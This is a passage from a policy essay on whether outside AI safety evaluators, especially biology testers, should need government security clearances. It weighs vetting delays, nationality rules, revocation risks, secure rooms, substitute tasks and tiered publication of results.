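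Many academics distrust this kind of screening because of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration prosecuted dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and then dropped nearly all the charges. In about 30 percent of its 77 cases, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese partners or funding. Often the rules hadn't required disclosure, or the partners and funding didn't exist. A jury convicted only one professor, the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who had lied to Pentagon investigators about joining a Chinese recruitment program.

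Toby Smith of AAU told Military Times that investigators had mistaken co-authorship for direct contact and old ties for current ones. He expects software trained on publication records to repeat these errors. A 2025 report by Republican members of a House committee, written partly with AI tools, gives his concern some support. It named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding.

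China does recruit foreign scientists, as the Lieber case shows. US intelligence agencies expect China to use its talent pool and its partnerships abroad to try to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. The shortage of convictions is also weak evidence that there was little to find, because a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a security officer can reasonably refuse access on much less evidence. Two people checking 27,000 awards will also probably miss some real cases.

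Lieber is an American, so a rule against foreigners would not have kept him out, and it would have excluded Chinese colleagues who had disclosed everything. Checking a person's funding and outside jobs is a better way to find someone like him, if an analyst who understands the subject reads the results. David Cattler, former head of the agency that handles clearances, thinks software should help human analysts judge context and intent. The Pentagon won't reveal its criteria, which makes them harder to evade but leaves an innocent researcher unable to tell which old collaboration has counted against her.

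Suspicion can also drive away researchers whom no rule excludes. The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. He is only one person, and he stayed in the American industry. Others might return to China, which would help it directly. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the competition for AI talent largely zero-sum, in that each Chinese researcher who moves to the United States is one fewer for China.

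### Citizens who would stay away

Many American citizens who could pass an investigation still wouldn't want a clearance. Academics might object to official reviews of their papers, because a year's delay makes a paper much less useful to someone seeking tenure. Dias and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of vetting under the pathogen laws from that of inspections and permits, so their results don't show how many academics would leave.

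Some people would object to the secrecy duty itself. An evaluator who spent a month testing a model in 2026 might still have to ask an official in 2046 whether she could discuss what she had learned. This is a particular problem for researchers who work on AI safety in order to warn the public. Others have nothing to hide but don't want investigators questioning their relatives. An inexpensive survey of people who already test models could replace guesses about how many of them would accept these terms.

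Small organizations face a different obstacle, because they need a sponsor and a classified contract before their staff can get clearances. If a law required clearances for hazardous but unclassified tests, a nonprofit with twelve employees could not comply unless the law also gave it a sponsor. Large defense contractors would have a great advantage, although few of them have tested as many AI models as the nonprofits have.

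### A team of twenty

An invented team of 20 biologists shows how these losses add up. The assumptions are only illustrative:

- Nine members are foreign-born, in line with the 43 percent figure. Four of them have become citizens. Of the other five, one works from Rotterdam and one is an Iranian on a student visa.
- One American has invented his doctorate.
- Two American professors won't let officials review their papers, one other American refuses lifelong secrecy, and another won't answer medical questions from an employer.
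- Six people already have FBI approval to work with pathogens, and three Americans already have Secret clearances through other jobs.
- The developer gives two weeks' notice and then a week of access. An employer's check takes ten days, and a government records check takes a month.
- The team's employer has a facility clearance, and everyone who applies for a personal clearance gets one.

| Rung | Who drops out | Testers left eventually | Testers ready for the week |
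|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and affiliation check | Nobody | 20 | 20 |
| Employer's background check | The man with the false doctorate | 19 | 19 |
| Government check without clearance, on the FBI's terms | The virologist in Rotterdam and the Iranian student | 17 | 6 |
| Security clearance | The other three non-citizens, the two professors and the person who refuses lifelong secrecy | 11 | 3 |
| Clearance with continuing suitability assessment | The person who won't answer medical questions | 10 | 3 |

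For a one-week test, the wait for clearances would exclude more people than the nationality rule. Even if all 20 members were citizens, 16 could eventually get clearances, but only three would have them in time. For a permanent team with a year's notice, the delays would be over, and the nationality rule would exclude the most people.

The team could also lose its expertise in some subjects. Suppose its work covers ten subjects, such as different families of viruses, with two specialists in each. If the nine people lost to a clearance requirement are spread at random, about two subjects will eventually have no specialist. During the test week, three people can cover at most three subjects, leaving at least seven without a specialist. The remaining testers could still ask the model about those subjects, but they might not recognize a dangerous answer.

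In the example, the employer's check catches the only person with a false record, and the stricter checks catch nobody else. This result follows from the example's assumptions. A real team might include someone secretly paid by a foreign government, which investigators might discover but an employer couldn't.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. If it had learned of the test on March 19 and requested a new Secret clearance that day, the average contractor's wait would have ended on October 2. To have a newly cleared person ready for April 2, it would have had to request the clearance by mid-September 2025. A standing government contract could justify clearing people that early, but only if it included enough classified work to satisfy the rule against stockpiling cleared employees.

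### Clearances that the government can withdraw

Even if every evaluator were cleared, the government could later exclude some of them by revoking or suspending their clearances. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) during Trump's first term. He also told them to suspend clearances at organizations associated with Krebs, including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, while officials reviewed whether those clearances were in the national interest.

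Trump gave his reasons in the White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*. He accused Krebs of using CISA to suppress conservative opinions about the 2020 election and Covid-19, and of falsely denying that the election was rigged. He wrote that people who engaged in or supported such conduct must not have access to the nation's secrets. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that Trump fired Krebs in 2020 over a statement that called the election, which Trump lost, "the most secure in American history".

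The order contains no accusations against any other SentinelOne employee. SentinelOne said in *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025) that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it didn't expect a material effect on its business. A week later Krebs told colleagues he was leaving, according to CRN's *Krebs Leaves SentinelOne Amid Trump Administration Fight*.

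The suspension had little effect on SentinelOne because very little of its work required a clearance. An evaluation group that needed one for every tester would have had to stop testing. Universities can lose clearances too. On the same day, Trump suspended clearances at the University of Pennsylvania because of its association with Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor* (2025).

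A small organization could lose its cleared work even if the government acted against only one person. The National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* warns that revoking a company officer's clearance can endanger the company's eligibility. The director of a nonprofit often speaks for it in public. If she criticized an official's handling of a model, she would risk her colleagues' work as well as her own.

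Courts offer limited protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a board reviewing a federal employee's dismissal couldn't reconsider the judgment that he was a security risk. Later courts have applied the same reasoning to many discrimination and retaliation claims, but they have been more willing to examine how the government reached a decision. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the revocation of Mark Zaid's clearance. Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, had lost it along with others on a presidential list. The judge found it likely that the government had retaliated against him for his choice of clients and had broken the law by not giving him an individual hearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*.

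The government appealed. At the hearing in May 2026, a Justice Department lawyer said that if a president revoked the clearance of every lawyer who represented Republicans, courts couldn't review the decision. Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* reports that he named impeachment, elections and new legislation as the only remedies. *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) adds that he took the same view of a revocation over race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. If judges accept this argument, an evaluator who loses her clearance for publishing an unwelcome result will have no legal remedy either.

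The government needs to be able to withdraw clearances quickly so that a suspected spy can't keep reading secrets until a trial ends. No AI evaluator is publicly known to have lost a clearance over a finding, but evaluators would know about Krebs and about the government's dispute with Anthropic, and they might soften a report without being asked. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge found unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety, while a Washington appeals court accepted the Pentagon's security reasons.

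Evaluators without clearances also have limited independence, because the developer decides whether to give them access to its model. If the law also required a clearance, either the developer or the government could stop a test. If the requirement applied only to classified material, an evaluator who lost her clearance could at least continue the rest of her work.

### Dividing the work between institutions

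A government could keep most outside testers by reserving only the secret part of the work for cleared staff. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from Oxford's Martin School, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues propose a way to decide who should build each test. They first ask which organizations are capable, considering the expertise, money, model access and classified information the test needs. They then ask which of those would be fastest and which would be independent enough, given how serious the risk is.

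They apply the method to three examples:

| Test | Classified information | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, using deep access to the model | Possibly needed | AI safety institutes and other public bodies, in-house |
| Whether a model's unclassified information helps people toward a biological weapon, using uplift trials | Probably not needed | Outside groups with public funding; developers might also have to build some tests |
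| Whether a model helps with cyberattacks, using ordinary access | Mostly not needed | Outside groups with public funding; developers might also have to build some tests |

Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating how many clearances this work needs. They point out that much biological testing concerns methods and troubleshooting, which aren't sensitive. Public money would make outside groups less dependent on the developers they assess. The memo's 15 authors include people from SecureBio and Apollo Research, which might benefit from such funding.

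The proposal sorts tests by the information that goes into them, so it barely addresses the hazardous answers they could produce. An uplift trial built entirely from public sources could still produce a workable attack plan, which the outside group would then hold. The group would need rules for protecting the plan and perhaps a background check for the few people who could read it.

A clearance rule would still exclude foreign specialists from the in-house tests, which concern the gravest risks. Government staff could ask an outside virologist unclassified questions without saying why they needed the answers, although she would probably guess. Thurnherr and colleagues also recognize that a government institute could become a single point of failure if it lost its funding. Lost funding isn't the only risk, since the US center kept its funding and still had to stop publishing its assessments.

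The team of 20 could divide a single test in a similar way. The three cleared members would compare some answers with a classified reference while their colleagues wrote ordinary questions and probed the model. This works well when each answer stands alone, but badly in a long conversation, where an expert chooses her next question by judging the last reply. If only cleared staff may judge the replies, an uncleared expert has to stop and wait for them, and whatever they tell her could reveal classified information.

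The division would also fail if officials reserved every dangerous answer, even the unclassified ones, for cleared staff. Three people would then have to mark answers on ten subjects, and the team would be no better off than under a full clearance rule.

### Secure rooms and harmless tasks

Another possibility is to leave the experts uncleared and control where they work. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that outside groups could work on the developer's servers at its offices, or use research interfaces that give them more access than customers have. Only three scientists took part in SecureBio's expert probing of GPT-5.5, so they could easily have worked in a secure room. The developer could search bags, record sessions and keep every transcript on its own machines.

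A room prevents copying, but the expert still leaves with what she remembers. Requiring people to work in a room also excludes some of the people it is meant to include. The virologist in Rotterdam would need to travel and might need a visa, and a professor might be teaching that week. Rooms are impractical for a trial with hundreds of beginners. If the work is classified, the room needs government accreditation, which is slow, and the people inside need clearances anyway.

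Harmless substitute tasks avoid most of these problems, because a tester who sees only harmless material has little to leak. Foreigners, students and small organizations can take part, and the results are easier to publish. But substitute tasks leave some doubt about how the model would handle the dangerous task.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* uses an invented example to show what substitutes can and can't establish. A developer gives its model a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting and sets a threshold beforehand of 60 percent, the score of a science undergraduate. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, since the real task is harder than the test, but a higher score would be only weak evidence of that skill, and the developer would need further tests.

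Harmless substitute tests are therefore best used as a first stage. If a model fails one, nobody needs to run the dangerous test or decide who may see its answers. But strong models no longer fail, and evaluators learn very little about them from the first stage. GPT-5.5, for example, beat every human expert on SecureBio's virology test, which contains no overtly hazardous material. The harder questions that remain are also the most hazardous, and experts who can see only harmless tasks can't help with them.

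### Publishing results in tiers

Academics might accept more restrictions on what they handle if they knew what they could publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out three levels of disclosure for biology tests, based on discussions among experts and the Forum's member developers.

| Tier | Who sees the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
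| Public | Everyone | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, important suppliers and go-betweens | Full descriptions of a threat, detailed methods and detailed analysis |
| Private | The developer and others directly responsible for safety, sometimes including government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private question sets |

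An uncleared professor could publish a respectable paper from work in the first tier. It could describe her participants, explain how she analyzed the results and include a sample question with the name of the virus removed. Details of a model's weakness could also go to more people once the developer had fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months. A duty of secrecy that ends after a year is much easier to accept than a lifelong one.

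However, the tier can change with the result. If a model crosses a threshold for dangerous capability, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful details private and publish little more than a risk level. The professor therefore can't know before the test whether she will be able to publish a paper about it. Readers will also see detailed evidence for reassuring results but very little for worrying ones, so a developer can dispute the worrying ones more easily.

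The Forum lists the kinds of people who might belong to a trusted network, but doesn't set criteria for admitting them or say who would decide. The plan to share the bird flu details with approved readers failed over the same questions in 2012. If each developer answers them alone, it may end up trusting only people it already knows, which would exclude newcomers and foreigners about as effectively as a clearance rule.

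STREAM deals with the narrower problem of how readers can trust a report when part of it is missing. Its 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests cover matters such as the number of questions, who marked the answers and which safeguards were on. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. One invented example is a question about altering a pathogen, with the pathogen, the gene and about 600 words of laboratory steps blacked out. A reader can still see how much detail the test demanded.

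A developer doesn't lose points for withholding hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Only a few people then need to read the sensitive material, and they can vouch for it to everyone else. The criteria on graders could also reveal the drawback of a clearance rule, because a report would have to describe the people who marked the answers, and readers might notice, for example, that three generalists had marked questions on ten subjects.

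STREAM measures how clearly a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can still score well. Its first version covers sets of questions and isn't sufficient for uplift trials or expert probing, which produce some of the most sensitive transcripts. The value of the outside statement also depends on the body that makes it. If that body is a government office, officials could stop it from commenting. A developer could reduce this risk by asking two bodies in different countries to read the withheld details. However, each would need permission to see them, and the American government has already tried to keep new models from British testers.
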